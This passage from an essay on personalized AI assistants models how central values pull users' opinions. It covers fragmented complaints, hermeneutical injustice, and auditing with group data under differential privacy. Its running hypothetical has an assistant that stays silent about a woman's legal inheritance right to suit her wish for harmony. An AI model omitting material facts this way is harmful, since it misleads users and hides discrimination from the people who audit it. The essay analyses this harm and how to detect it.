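\alpha_C = \alpha\,\frac{w_{\text{const}}}{\lambda+w_{\text{const}}}.
$$

Suppose two sub-cultures do best at +1 and −1 on some question, conditions are stable, and the groups have no contact. With purely personal assistants, each group settles at its own best value. If developers add central values at 0, with $w_{\text{const}}$ also at 0.1, then $\alpha_C$ is 0.05 and the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Contact between the groups would draw them even closer together.

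A neutral midpoint is the mildest case. If the developers' values are at +1, the first group doesn't move and the second moves from −1 to 0. In this model, limits that fit the majority don't affect it, so developers who listened only to the majority would see no sign of harm. The comparison with bounded personalization is loose, though, because the central values here pull on every opinion, whereas Gârbacea's limits would rule out only certain behaviour.

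An extension of the model lets people belong to several sub-cultures at once, but it represents their interests as a weighted combination of those sub-cultures' norms. Someone who belonged equally to the groups at +1 and −1 would settle at 0, even if people who belong to both groups need something else. In the P-and-Q example, the extension would pull all ten people in the overlap toward X. A modeller could fix this by treating the overlap as a sub-culture of its own, but would first have to know that it differs.

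Other assumptions limit the model. The delay follows almost directly from the definition of $\alpha$ as a pull toward the past, so the equations show what such a pull would do but not how strong it is in real assistants. Movement toward $E$ also counts as success, so if $E$ contains the custom that daughters give up land, Leila counts as better off for accepting it. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that society can move in a harmful direction, such as when human rights protections erode, and that attachment to earlier values would then protect people.

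### Complaints that depend on comparison

The Black women at General Motors worked at one plant under one seniority rule, so they could compare who had lost their jobs. If an assistant doesn't tell fifty women like Leila about their legal right, it may give each of them a different, plausible reason not to make a claim. One woman may read that her brothers have looked after their mother and another that court cases are slow, and neither answer looks like discrimination on its own.

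In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the same difficulty in online advertising. They use "epistemic fragmentation" for the isolation of consumers who each see only the ads aimed at them. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* contrasts this with an advertisement on the London Underground that critics said promoted an unhealthy body image. Hundreds of thousands of passengers could see it, and some wrote graffiti on it. Only 387 people complained, but that was enough for the regulator to act. If advertisers had shown the same image only to selected people on their phones, those who objected would not have known who else had seen it.

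Many harms from targeting also depend on who sees a message, not on what it contains. A casino advertisement may be harmless to most people but dangerous to a gambling addict. An advertiser can also do harm by omission, for instance by showing job openings only to men. Milano calls these contextual harms and adds that machine learning is bad at identifying them. The assistant's silence about Leila's inheritance would be a harm of this kind, because nothing in the answer is false or offensive.

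Milano and colleagues argue that the two obvious remedies fail. Teaching consumers to be more careful doesn't help much, because even a sophisticated person is vulnerable when she can't see what others receive. Monitoring by platforms or regulators fails because they mostly don't know each person's circumstances. This objection to monitoring is weaker for chatbots, since users often describe their circumstances in the conversation, so the company may have information that an outside regulator lacks.

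Chatbot answers are also harder to compare than advertisements, which two people can place side by side to see that they differ. Two women who compare a chatbot's advice will almost always find differences, because they asked in different words and because a model's answers vary at random. They would need many answers to tell personalization from chance.

Isolation can also make it harder for people to understand what has happened to them. Philosophers use the term hermeneutical injustice for cases where people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience. The standard example is women whose employers or colleagues harassed them before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Women developed that concept by talking to each other. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025) argues that profiling can deplete the stock of shared concepts and make injustice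 hard to discover. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) applies the idea to advertising, where targeting also determines which people encounter which concepts. If Leila's assistant always describes her problem as a family quarrel, she may never see it as a problem that many daughters share.

These arguments describe what isolation makes likely, but they don't measure how many complaints it has prevented. People who use personalized assistants still talk to friends, read the news and join organizations. They can also deliberately rebuild the common view. Milano, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2021) describe broadcasters who asked their audiences to send in the political advertisements they had received, which let researchers and campaigners analyse the targeting. Users could pool their chatbot answers too, as 80 ChatGPT users did when they donated their records to Dash and colleagues.

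### Why audits need group data, and what it costs in privacy

Pooled answers reveal a pattern only if somebody knows who received each one. Suppose 10,000 people with the same legal rights ask an assistant about an inheritance. Half are women, and a tenth of each sex belongs to Leila's community. The assistant mentions the legal share to 60% of the women in that community and to 95% of everyone else.

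| What the auditor knows about users | How often answers mention the legal share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% overall |
| Gender | 91.5% for women, 95% for men |
| Community | 77.5% inside it, 95% outside |
| Both | 60% for women in the community, 95% for everyone else |

An auditor with no group data would see a small general fault. An auditor who knew only each person's community would wrongly conclude that the assistant was failing the men in that community too. The assistant could produce this pattern just by responding to users' stated wishes for harmony, so removing demographic labels from its data would hide the pattern without ending it.

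Common limits make such an audit easier to interpret. If a rule requires everyone to learn about their legal share, the 60% is a violation, whatever the women prefer. Without such a rule, the company could reply that it had given each woman the kind of answer she liked. Bounded personalization therefore gives auditors a standard, though they still need the data.

Auditors can do part of the work by inventing users and sending the same question with different user descriptions. This protects real people, but the result can depend on which cues the descriptions use, and an invented profile can't easily reproduce months of conversation. Auditors also have to think of the right combination of traits in advance.

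Real group data carry risks. Gârbacea recommends both regular demographic audits and collecting no more data than necessary, but these aims conflict. A record that links Leila to her community, her religion and a question about claiming land could harm her if her family obtained it. Members of small groups are also the easiest to identify.

Gârbacea hopes that technical methods such as federated learning and differential privacy will ease the conflict. Federated learning trains a shared model while users' data stay on their own devices. This reduces central collection but doesn't help an auditor find out who received which answers. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. For a simple count, the usual noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger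 privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the count will typically be wrong by about 14 people. For the 500 women in the example, that changes the rate by about 3 percentage points, and the gap remains obvious. For a group of 20, it changes the rate by about 70 points, which makes the figure useless. Weaker privacy would make the figure usable, but people in the smallest groups have the most to fear from exposure.

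The conflict is less severe than it first appears, because the auditor needs to know users' groups but the assistant doesn't. An independent body could ask a sample of users to state their own groups, keep the answers from the company, and delete them after the audit, without permanently labeling every user. A random sample would again include few people from small groups, so the auditor would do better to recruit through organizations that those people trust. These organizations could also help decide which questions to test. Women under the closest family supervision might still stay away, so even a careful audit could underestimate the harm to them.
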